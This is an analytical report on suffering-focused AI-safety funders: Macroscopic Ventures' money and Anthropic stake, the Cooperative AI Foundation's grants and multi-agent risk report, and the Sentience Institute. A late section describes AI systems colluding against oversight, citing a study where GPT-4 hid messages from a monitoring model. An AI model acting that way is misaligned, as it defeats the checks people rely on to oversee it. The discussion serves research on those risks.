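| Date | Reported wealth |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | About $45 million |
| Late May 2021 | About $350 million, mostly illiquid |
| September 2021 | About $550 million, mostly illiquid |
| July 2022 | About $200 million |

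The tokens alone could account for most of this. The original 11.2 million would have been worth $550 million at about $49 each, and FTT traded well above that price at its peak in September 2021. The charity had already sold some tokens by then and also held other investments, so this comparison is rough.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, four months after the last figure in the table, and its token became almost worthless. The $200 million may therefore overstate what the charity had left. About $30 million was stuck in a frozen FTX account, and the charity asked the bankruptcy court to release it. CryptoSlate's headline about clawing money back refers to this request, not to a claim by FTX's estate against the charity. It is unclear how the request ended, or whether the estate ever made such a claim.

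Donnelly bought the tokens under an offer open to other early employees and gave them away instead of keeping the profit. But the profit depended on a price the public couldn't get, and people who bought the token later and still held it in November 2022 lost nearly all of their investment. A donor might reasonably be uneasy about this even if nobody at the charity knew anything was wrong at FTX.

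### Shares in Anthropic

The nonprofit invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn led the $124 million Series A in 2021. According to the EA Forum, the other investors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried led the Series B in 2022, which raised $580 million according to Anthropic's announcement. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested in that round.

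The EA Forum doesn't give the size of the nonprofit's stake. Its 2026 entry calls the two rounds "past investments", which could mean that the nonprofit has sold its shares or only that it bought them some time ago. An undated recruitment post by Macroscopic Ventures mentions "novel regulatory questions around AI-related investments", so it evidently still holds or makes such investments.

The nonprofit's early stake in Anthropic could explain how it recovered. If it had only $200 million in 2022 and lost some of that when FTX collapsed, it could hardly plan to spend $100 million a year for long without new money. It may also have received donations or made other profitable investments. Some of the $100 million will go into investments, which may eventually pay for later grants.

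### How it described its aims

In 2021 the association's stated purpose was to improve the quality of life of future generations by researching technological risks and promoting ways to prevent them, according to business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021). The EA Forum's entry still used almost the same words in December 2023.

"Quality of life" suits a suffering-focused funder because it concerns how well future people live and leaves open whether there should be many of them. But a mainstream longtermist could equally read it as a commitment to a happy future. Readers couldn't tell from the phrase alone that the nonprofit prioritized preventing suffering.

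Macroscopic Ventures' profile on a job site now describes it as supporting people who are helping to build "a future guided by reason and compassion". The word "compassion" is a little closer to a concern with suffering, but almost any charity could use this description.

The nonprofit was much more direct with job applicants. Macroscopic Ventures' *Operations Manager*, a 2025 job advertisement, asks for "alignment with our values: suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". It ends with the phrase about reason and compassion, this time adding "for all". The difference has a practical reason, since a grantee who works on protecting AI models from theft can do the job well whatever her view of population ethics, while an employee may influence which projects get money. Still, grant applicants also have reason to want to know the funder's values, because those values help determine which projects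 it will continue to support.

Macroscopic Ventures' short public descriptions leave out its moral views, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk still states its own on its website.

The list of subjects also changed. In 2023 it consisted largely of academic fields: AI, decision theory, game theory, cause prioritization, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. The current list is organized around problems, such as fanatical ideologies and the welfare of AI systems. It drops population ethics, on which the two groups of longtermists disagree most, and adds animal welfare, which many mainstream longtermists consider a separate cause.

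### From malevolent leaders to a funding area

One of the current areas can be traced to *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published in April 2020. Althaus was listed as the nonprofit's vice president soon afterwards. The paper is about people who score high on what psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Its main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

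The argument starts from the observation that a few people with such traits have reached the top of powerful states and caused some of the worst catastrophes in history. A lack of scruples can help someone gain power and makes them more dangerous once they have it. A malevolent leader may start wars, destroy trust between countries and purge anyone who gives honest advice, all of which make it harder to handle a dangerous new technology.

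Advanced AI could then remove the limits on such a leader. Today's dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and the dictators themselves eventually die. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would need far fewer people, and could instruct it to keep enforcing his wishes after his death. If he were also sadistic or vengeful, he might use it to cause suffering on purpose.

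Althaus and Baumann mainly proposed developing tests of malevolence that people can't easily manipulate, and using them when selecting people for very influential positions. Questionnaires are of little use because an ambitious psychopath will lie. They also discussed selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies if people ever use genetic technology to produce highly intelligent children, but warned that this could have serious unintended consequences.

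Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 16 malevolent people and 49 others, so about three quarters of those flagged would be innocent, and it would miss four malevolent candidates. Whoever ran the test would also have considerable power over who could hold office, and a malevolent ruler would want to control it.

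The nonprofit now puts more weight on people's access to powerful AI. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives compute governance and information security as examples of how it tries to prevent catastrophic misuse, and neither requires measuring a politician's personality. Compute governance means tracking or controlling the specialized chips that developers need to train and run powerful AI systems. Information security can stop someone from stealing a finished model and removing its safeguards.

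The area has also grown to include fanatical ideologies. A fanatic may sincerely believe that unbelievers deserve endless punishment without being sadistic or psychopathic. A personality test would probably miss such a person, but controls on chips and models would apply to them too.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control of the world, and a 20% chance that whoever does so is malevolent. The chance of permanent malevolent rule is then 2%. Screening that halved the share of malevolent people among possible rulers would reduce it to 1%. Security measures that halved the chance of anyone taking control would do the same, and would also reduce the chance of permanent rule by people who aren't malevolent from 8% to 4%.

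Both groups of longtermists can support either approach, since both would consider a permanent regime run by a sadist terrible. Althaus and Baumann argued that the work was valuable from many moral perspectives.

However, the two groups value the additional four points differently. A mainstream longtermist would count an incurious but fairly kind dictatorship that kept everyone on Earth forever as an existential catastrophe, because it would waste most of humanity's potential. Someone focused on suffering might mind it much less, and might even prefer it to a freer future in which billions of planets have their own rulers and wars.

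Controls on access can also backfire. If only a few companies or governments are allowed to own enough chips to build the most powerful systems, outsiders will find it harder to misuse those systems, but an insider will find it easier to dominate everyone else. Whether the controls reduce the danger from malevolent people therefore depends on the character of the insiders, which is the concern Althaus and Baumann started with.

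### AI conflict, AI welfare and animals

The nonprofit's oldest large commitment is to preventing conflict between AI systems. In May 2021 it pledged $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation. In September it pledged $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a new laboratory, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by Vincent Conitzer, who worked with Caspar Oesterheld on the mathematics of safe Pareto improvements. The lab's subject requires no particular moral view, although its funder is suffering-focused.

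AI welfare concerns how people should treat AI systems if those systems can have experiences that are good or bad for them. Nobody knows whether any current system can. The problem could become very large because companies can copy digital minds as easily as other software, so one badly treated system might become millions. The nonprofit has supported New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, whose $6 million endowment in 2024 came from more than one donor.

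Suffering-focused and mainstream longtermists both have reason to want research on whether AI systems can suffer and how to prevent it, but they may disagree about what to do with the answer. If digital minds could be extremely happy, a classical utilitarian might want to create as many as possible. On many suffering-focused views, creating them would have little or no value and would carry some risk that a few would have terrible lives.

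Animal welfare is less obviously a longtermist priority, but grants for it have direct effects that appear within years and that outsiders can check. That is an advantage for someone with the doubts Clifton had when he moved from the Center on Long-Term Risk to lead these grants. Helping animals today may still have unpredictable effects on later generations.

### How much it gives

Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's entry on it, last updated in April 2026. But in an advertisement from 2025, the nonprofit described the same amount as its allocation for grants and "impact investing" combined. Unless it spent more than planned, it therefore gave somewhat less than $30 million in grants that year.

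Macroscopic Ventures later described itself as a team of 14 "deploying up to $100M this year", again counting grants and investments together. The post is undated, so the year is uncertain. The full $100 million would be more than three times the 2025 allocation. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's team working on global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from AI and pandemics, expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures is thus a large funder in AI conflict and AI welfare but a fairly small one in AI safety as a whole.

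Its grantees also include the Institute for Law and AI. In 2026 it joined Astralis Foundation in a call for proposals that is much closer to mainstream AI safety. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. Astralis runs the program, and its advisers include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on October 23, and final decisions are expected within eight weeks.

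The call warns about AI-designed biological weapons, systems that escape human control, and small groups that gain power nobody can check. It suggests middle powers could independently evaluate AI systems or help verify agreements between the great powers. A suffering-focused donor might mainly value verifying agreements, because it could prevent an escalating conflict, while a mainstream donor would probably value all of it.

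### Should a funder of AI safety own part of an AI company?

Macroscopic Ventures funds work on AI governance and policy, and some of the rules its grantees might recommend would cost AI companies money. If it still owns shares in Anthropic, such rules would cost it money too. For illustration, if it held $500 million of shares, a law that reduced Anthropic's value by 10% would cost it $50 million, more than its entire allocation for 2025.

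The same conflict could affect grants on AI welfare. If researchers conclude that AI systems deserve protection, companies might have to spend money on treating them well or give up profitable uses of them. Research on how AI systems bargain seems less affected, since Anthropic would lose little if systems became better at keeping their agreements.

This can matter even when a funder acts in good faith. The funder might find a critic of Anthropic slightly less persuasive than a critic of OpenAI. Applicants might also avoid criticizing Anthropic because they know where the money comes from, and then the funder would never see the proposals it had discouraged. Knutsson worried about much the same thing in 2019, when a large grant and a set of communication guidelines arrived together.

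Investors in Anthropic's Series A and Series B gave money to the company itself, whereas someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually pays another shareholder. If that money helped Anthropic join the race to build powerful AI, the investors may have increased the danger that their grants were meant to reduce.

Supporters of such investments can reply that the profits go to charity. Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit, so it can spend its profits from Anthropic on work that might otherwise go unfunded, including work on neglected subjects like AI welfare. Supporters can also argue that Anthropic presented itself as a safety company from the beginning, and that it was better for its early money to come from people who cared about safety. That second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a small shareholder has little influence over a company, and other investors would probably have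 replaced a small contribution.

The best argument for owning the shares is that they may be worth most when money is most useful. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The AI shares will be worth $70 million if progress is fast and $10 million if it is slow, while an ordinary fund will be worth $40 million either way. Both are worth $40 million on average. But if each dollar of safety grants does three times as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares will do 110 units of good on average and the ordinary fund 80, where one unit is the good done by $1 million of grants when progress is slow.

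However, this hedge can fail if a reckless company overtakes Anthropic, because the shares may then lose their value just as the danger becomes greatest. A fall in AI shares could also hurt many safety organizations at once. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A further $40 billion a year in funding depends on two stock market listings. Groups that investigate AI companies may therefore come to rely on money that shrinks when those companies do badly.

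The problem also affects mainstream longtermist funders. Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, and Moskovitz invested in the same Anthropic Series A, so the main sources of money on both sides had a stake in the company from its first large round. An organization that wanted to criticize Anthropic couldn't avoid the conflict simply by applying to a funder with different moral views.

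Macroscopic Ventures could reduce the conflict without giving up the profits. It could publish the size of its stake and a timetable for selling it, keep the people who manage the shares out of grant decisions, and fund some of Anthropic's critics. Selling everything immediately would remove the incentive but give up any later gains that could have paid for grants. How worthwhile that would be depends mainly on what share of the nonprofit's assets the stake makes up, which outsiders don't know.

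## How did the Cooperative AI Foundation win support outside both camps, and what has it paid for?

The Cooperative AI Foundation attracted AI companies, universities and governments by working on how AI systems that act for different people will deal with each other, a problem that concerns them whatever their ethics. Prominent outsiders joined its board at the start, but outside money took longer to arrive. Nearly all its income in 2023 and 2024 came from its founding funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), and its $10 million fund with Google DeepMind and others dates from June 2026. Most of its grants have paid for academic research on cooperation, though a few deal directly with spite, coercion and war.

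### From a research paper to a charity

The research agenda came before the foundation's funding. In 2020 the political scientist Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which set out the skills AI systems would need to cooperate with people and each other. These skills included making commitments, so that nobody is tempted to break a deal, and building institutions, from informal norms to legal systems. The first workshop on cooperative AI took place the same year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

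On May 4, 2021, Dafoe and others made the argument to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground". They also used it to announce the new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. On its first website, the foundation reported a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research and named five prospective trustees.

This order of events probably helped, because researchers could read a scientific case for the field, by people they knew, before anyone asked them to take money from a little-known Swiss nonprofit. Suffering-focused researchers had meanwhile reached the same subject separately, through Jesse Clifton's agenda on conflict between AI systems. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Clifton was working for both the Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk by March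 2022.

### Who governs it

The table lists everyone who has served as a trustee. The dates come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) and from *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a copy of its entry in the charity register.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI | Since June 2021, chair until May 2025 |
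| Gillian Hadfield | Professor of government and computer science at Johns Hopkins University | Since June 2021, chair since May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Chief scientific officer of Microsoft | Founding trustee, current status unclear |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Founding trustee, left in March 2025 |
| Ruairí Donnelly | President of the founding funder | Founding trustee, left in June 2025 |
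| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister | Since May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures | Since June 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind and University College London | Since October 2025 |

Horvitz appears among the trustees on the Foundation's website but not in the May 2026 copy of the register entry.

Hadfield, Horvitz and Tang are the best evidence of support from outside both camps, because each was already prominent in law, computer science or government. The AI companies' involvement is harder to interpret, because they can use research on cooperation but also have an interest in what a charity recommends about their products. Two current trustees and several of the Foundation's advisers work at Google DeepMind.

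The founding funder has always had one seat on the board. Donnelly resigned on June 6, 2025, and Clifton joined the board the same day. One trustee can't outvote the others, but a charity that depends on a single donor has reason to listen to that donor. Trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000, after a recommendation from a committee that includes outside advisers.

A managing director and a research director ran the Foundation together until recently. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, would become its first chief executive in October.

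### "For the benefit of all"

In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation wanted to support research that would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all of humanity". It now says "the benefit of all". On its website, the Foundation explains the phrase by saying that some advances in cooperative AI may not benefit everyone, so it has to consider "different perspectives and values". Its legal purposes refer to the safety and health of the public. The shorter phrase could also include animals and digital minds, which a suffering-focused reader could welcome, but the Foundation doesn't give that explanation and may only have wanted a shorter slogan.

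The Foundation doesn't mention s-risks or suffering on its 2021 founding page, on its current mission page or in its 2024 trustees' report. It comes closest in the trustees' report, where it hopes that humanity will avoid "the worst cooperation failures involving AI", in a paragraph that ends with "a flourishing future for all". Someone focused on suffering can support the first aim, a mainstream longtermist can support both, and a computer scientist with no view about the long-term future has no reason to object to either.

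The Foundation's method is more recognizably effective altruist than its ethics. It judges research by importance, neglectedness and tractability, a test that effective altruists made popular. It also prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support.

The Foundation doesn't explain its funder's moral views. Its trustees have very different backgrounds and may have no shared ethics to disclose, and it names its funder at the top of its website, so anyone can look further. But Macroscopic Ventures also leaves its ethics out of its own short public descriptions, so a grantee could easily miss that the money comes from people who prioritize preventing suffering.

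### The money

The Cooperative AI Foundation spent very little in its first full year and then grew quickly. These figures come from the 2024 accounts and its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42 million | £1.97 million | £2.37 million |
| Total spending | £0.09 million | £2.35 million | £1.73 million |
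| Spending on grants | None | £1.81 million | £1.03 million |
| Reserves at the end of the year | £2.46 million | £2.08 million | £2.72 million |

Polaris Ventures, as the founding funder was then called, gave £1,948,409 in 2023, which was all the Foundation received in donations that year. It gave $3 million for 2024, again nearly all the donations. Both payments were part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, which was presumably part of the original $15 million. Because that commitment covered 2023 and 2024, it will run out by the end of 2026 unless the funder has renewed it.

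Money wasn't the main constraint in 2024. The Foundation had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research. It funded three of about 350 applications, for a total of £657,000, and two more, worth about £170,000, were awaiting revisions. At the end of the year, it held about 18 times the £150,000 minimum its reserves policy required. Either its standards were very high or few applicants understood what it wanted. The Foundation seems to have suspected the second, because it rewrote its guidance to be more specific and added a short first stage to applications.

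The Foundation had more success with students. In 2024 its fellowship for doctoral students attracted 150 applications, and it accepted 16 people, eight with full funding. Of the 46 people at that year's summer school, 74% said it made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI.

### The grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 research grants in December 2024 and added five in July 2025, with four more still to be published. The 17 listed grants total about $3.7 million.

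| Type of work | Recipients and amounts |
|---|---|
| How AI agents can reason about each other and learn to cooperate | Carnegie Mellon ($500,000), Oxford (£166,370), Bonn (€172,000), New York University ($150,974), Harvard ($140,000), University College London (£10,000) |
| Tests, contests and measurement | Washington and Berkeley ($450,000), Michigan ($347,424), Washington ($293,574), MIT ($134,175) |
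| Human intentions, judgments and preferences | Stanford ($500,000), Harvard ($233,264), Cornell ($123,682) |
| AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises | Harvard ($213,707) |
| Spite, coercion and international security | Center on Long-Term Risk (£74,344), Uppsala (639,830 Swedish kronor), Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (373,000 kronor) |

Any large university might host most of these projects. At Stanford, for example, Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh show people simulated agents and ask which ones helped or hindered the others. The researchers expect the answers to depend on what an agent caused and what its actions reveal about its intentions. Grantees like these need no position on the long-term future, which is one way the Foundation gained support outside both camps. The projects in the last row of the table are closest to the concerns of s-risk researchers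 and account for only about a twentieth of the money.

### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

The Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Vincent Conitzer leads. According to the Foundation's *Announcements*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a suffering-focused funder, would give the lab another $3 million directly. The Center was also the only backer the Foundation had announced, so it paid for nearly all of the $3.5 million. Caspar Oesterheld, formerly of the Center on Long-Term Risk, joined Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon.

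The lab works on game theory for AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that, unlike with people, other agents could in principle read an AI agent's code and predict what it will do.

Suppose two agents have made a deal. Each gets 3 if both honor it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two ordinary agents will both cheat and get 1 each.

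If each agent can read the other's code first, one owner can choose a program that honors the deal with an exact copy of itself and cheats any other program. If the second owner chooses the same program, both get 3. If not, the first program cheats and the second owner gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the two agents can keep a deal without a court or a shared history.

Economists worked out versions of this idea in the 1980s. The simple rule is fragile, because even a harmless difference between the programs makes both cheat. It is also hard to predict a large neural network's behavior by inspecting it, and companies may not want rivals to inspect theirs, so the lab's subject is still mostly theory.

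### Spite and other unwanted goals

The grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk supports Mia Taylor's work on "other-regarding goals". An agent has such a goal if it cares, out of kindness or spite, whether others get what they want. Taylor is studying whether a model is more likely to pick up a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behavior that fits the goal.

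Training can reward spite without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 5. This move lowers the agent's score by 1 if developers score it on its own points, but raises its score by 4 if they score it on its lead over the rival, in which case training will encourage the move. An agent that learns a general preference for others' losses this way might keep it after training, when a rival's loss no longer benefits the agent.

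The grant is the clearest case of the Foundation funding work that its founding funder would value specifically for reducing s-risks. It is also one of the smaller grants, at under 3% of the total. Clifton led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025 and joined the Foundation's board that June, so he had close ties to both organizations around the time of the grant. The Foundation's public list doesn't show who approved it.

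### Two contests

The Foundation also pays for competitions, which draw in researchers who wouldn't apply for a grant. In 2023 it supported one based on Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which agents have partly conflicting interests and must deal with partners they haven't met before. The tasks tested coordination, bargaining and the enforcement of commitments. The prize pool was $10,000, and 117 teams made 672 submissions.

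Participants in the 2024 contest tried to build agents that would cooperate well in complex situations. The contest used Concordia, a system in which language models create open-ended worlds like those of a tabletop role-playing game. It drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, but only 15 did better than the organizers' best comparison agent, which suggests that the task was difficult, at least with the models of the time.

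### The report on multi-agent risks

The Foundation's best-known product is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report it published in February 2025. The report has 44 authors, including seven with positions at Google DeepMind and others from Anthropic, Meta and many universities, which shows how widely the Foundation could recruit. But seven of the 44 had held research grants from the Foundation, so the report isn't independent evidence that outsiders agree with it. Authors also didn't have to endorse every claim.

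Hammond and colleagues sort the ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong into three failure modes:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them without harming the others.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when sellers who should compete keep prices high.

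They then describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller knows more than a buyer about what is for sale, so they fail to agree on a trade that would suit both |
| Network effects | One agent's error spreads through many others |
| Selection pressures | Competition favors vengeful or deceptive agents |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Trading programs react to each other, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
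| Commitment and trust | A state automates its nuclear retaliation and then can't stop a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | Several harmless systems together have a dangerous ability that none has alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attack on one agent spreads to those it works with |

The argument aimed at mainstream safety researchers is that "alignment is not enough", because even if every AI system does what its owner wants, the owners may want different things and their agents may still fight. This is also the main reason suffering-focused researchers care about AI conflict, but Hammond and colleagues present it without the astronomical stakes. They mention existential catastrophe as a more speculative concern of other writers and prefer concrete examples "at a more modest scale".

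Two people with ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk helped lead the discussions that matter most for s-risks, Clifton on conflict and Oesterheld on commitment and trust. Those discussions cover extortion, brinkmanship, and the "commitment race", in which rivals hurry to bind themselves first. The idea of a commitment race came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former lead researcher at the Center.

### An experiment with emergency vehicles

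For one of the report's new experiments, Sumeet Motwani tested whether two competent drivers can fail together. An emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a two-lane road, and the cars ahead must clear a path. The experiment had three steps:

1. Motwani fine-tuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right. He fine-tuned another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 had written the training examples, and people had checked them.
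2. A version of GPT-4 that can interpret images looked at simulated road scenes and described them in words to both drivers.
3. Each driver chose an action, and the pair failed if they didn't leave a clear path.

Copies of GPT-3.5 without the special training failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialized pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Each specialized model had learned a sensible rule, but the two rules were incompatible.

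The difference is far too large to be chance, but the experiment's design made a large difference likely. The drivers in the experiment had no established convention in common, whereas real cars would follow the rules of the country they are in. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was simple, without complex sensors or continuous steering. It shows that testing AI systems one at a time can miss a failure that appears only when they interact, but it doesn't show how common such failures will be.

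Miscoordination is also the least worrying of the three failure modes in the long term. Hammond and colleagues expect it to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable, because the agents' own goals are part of the problem. Both groups of longtermists therefore have more reason to want experiments on conflict and collusion, although these are also harder to stage convincingly.

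### Influence so far

In 2024 the Foundation took part in drafting the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. It presented a shortened version of its unfinished report and said that later drafts included most of its additions on multi-agent risks. Researchers have also begun to use its categories. A review of safety tests for AI agents, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), includes multi-agent risks as a risk category and cites the seven factors.

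These are early signs that people find the ideas useful. Tilli cautioned in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (March 2025) that such work typically takes years to have measurable effects and that many of the funded projects hadn't finished. The Foundation's first impact report therefore focused on what it had done and why this might help.

### The 2026 funding call

*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation's biggest fund yet in June 2026. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization; Google DeepMind; and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the call. The announcement doesn't give each partner's share.

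Together they offer up to $10 million, nearly three times the total of the 17 earlier grants. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply by August 9 for grants of up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. The Foundation expected to announce the winners in autumn 2026.

The call is about "multi-principal" systems, in which agents belonging to many different people and companies meet on shared networks. It has four research areas:

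- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic simulations, such as virtual marketplaces, for testing many agents at once.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents acquire new abilities, become unstable or fail.
- **Agent infrastructure:** tests of the systems by which agents prove their identity, build reputations and make commitments.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large numbers of agents and limit the harm they do together.

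This is the strongest evidence that support has spread beyond longtermists. AI agents had become common products, and companies and governments now had practical reasons to want the research. The Foundation believes market forces will solve some of the problems, and wants to fund work on those that would otherwise be neglected.

The partnership could also pull the Foundation away from its founding funder's priorities. A project on reliable identities for shopping agents would fit the call but might do little about the worst conflicts. Research on commitment is more promising for both groups, since it could help agents settle disputes. Google's involvement also creates a conflict of interest, because the research may lead to rules for the kind of agents it sells.

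### Promises and threats

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* acknowledged in 2020 that better tools for cooperation can also help people and AI systems coerce others. The ability to make binding promises is the clearest example.

Suppose an AI agent threatens to disable a rival company's systems unless the company gives up a contract. The company would lose 30 by giving up the contract and 50 if attacked. The agent's owner would lose 10 by attacking and gain nothing once the company has refused, so the company can refuse without expecting an attack. But if the agent can bind itself to attack after a refusal, the company has to choose between losing 30 and losing 50, and it will probably give in.

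Being able to guarantee a promise can help an extortionist. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the data. If the data is worth $100,000 and the ransom is $40,000, a victim who thinks there is only a 20% chance of getting the data back expects to lose $20,000 by paying. With a guarantee, paying leaves the victim $60,000 better off than refusing. The sums are the same for a customer who pays a stranger $40,000 in advance for goods worth $100,000, so a tool that makes this sale possible also makes the extortion profitable.

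The Foundation's response is a rule it calls differential progress. It wants to advance skills that raise social welfare in many situations faster than skills equally useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others. Under this rule, a general device for unbreakable commitments would be a poor investment. Research on reputation would be a better one, since an agent known for keeping its word attracts business. An agent could also gain a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment. Other options are to let agents renegotiate their commitments or to keep a human in charge of the most dangerous ones.

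The rule is sensible but hard to apply. One of the Foundation's early grants, for £10,000, went to a project on "opponent shaping", in which an agent acts to influence what other agents learn. The project aimed to guide them away from outcomes that are bad for everyone. But an agent that can teach others to cooperate can presumably also teach them to give in. The Foundation has invited research on how far the beneficial skills can be developed separately, so it doesn't treat its own rule as proven.

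### Could the research help AI systems collude against people?

A related worry is that AI systems that cooperate well with each other may do so in ways that harm people. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another's work. If the two learned to cooperate, the checker might not report problems. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18% of the time, although nobody had trained either model to do it.

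Tilli, who works for the Foundation, addressed the broader concern in *Cooperative AI*, a 2024 post for newcomers to the field. She agreed that cooperation requires the same skills as deception, manipulation and extortion. But she argued that other developers are producing these skills anyway, so the field should study them and learn to encourage their good uses and suppress their harmful ones.

Some evidence supports the first part of her answer. German gas stations began using adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and the software apparently learned to avoid price wars without charitable support. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose afterwards, by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with some competition.

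However, the Foundation can't rely entirely on the claim that these skills will develop anyway. It tries to fund research that would be unlikely without its support, and if it succeeds, any dangerous discoveries in that research would also have been unlikely without it. The better defense is that the research includes ways to detect and prevent misuse. For example, the Uppsala grant pays Sophia Hatz to develop measures of how well AI systems can coerce others. But none of the 17 published grants is mainly about collusion, even though the Foundation's own report lists it as one of three basic failures. The oversight part of the 2026 call could fill that gap.

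Whether cooperation is beneficial also depends on whose interests researchers count. Imagine two gas stations that each earn 5 when they compete and 8 when they collude, while their customers lose 10 from the higher prices. Collusion is a gain of 6 if researchers count only the stations, but a loss of 4 if they also count the customers. A researcher who scores AI agents by how well they do together could therefore reward behavior that a regulator would want to stop.

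The Foundation's promise to benefit everyone should rule this out for customers, but it is less clear what the promise implies for digital minds that take no part in a deal. When discussing shared resources, Hammond and colleagues use "welfare" to mean how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, and they specify that they don't mean wellbeing. By that measure, the earlier deal in which two companies divide a data center full of suffering minds would count as perfect cooperation.

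## How did the Sentience Institute present its research to different donors, and what did it find?

The Sentience Institute began in 2017 with research for farmed-animal advocates. By 2022 it called its research longtermist, and it now mainly studies how people think about and treat digital minds. Animal-focused donors paid for much of the early work, and Jaan Tallinn, a mainstream longtermist, gave $50,000 in 2022. The Institute's national survey found more concern for sentient AI than the researchers had expected, and growing support for a ban on developing it. Advocates and academics have read the research, but there is little evidence that it changed their decisions.

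### Origins in the Effective Altruism Foundation

The Sentience Institute came out of Sentience Politics, an animal project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (later the Center on Long-Term Risk). In 2017 the project split in two. One half kept the name and ran political campaigns in German-speaking countries. Two of the project's staff, Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese (later Jacy Reese Anthis), set up the other half as the Sentience Institute, an independent American think tank. The Foundation gave them $60,000 to cover their costs until the end of the year.

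The two organizations stayed close for a while. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the Foundation, chaired the Institute's board in 2018. Sentience Institute's *Board Meeting Minutes* from that July record his comment that the term "s-risks" had made the worst futures a more accessible and exciting subject for people worried about existential risk. According to the minutes, a similar change of framing might have increased effective altruists' interest in moral circle expansion. So a year after the Institute opened, its board was thinking about how to reach mainstream longtermists.

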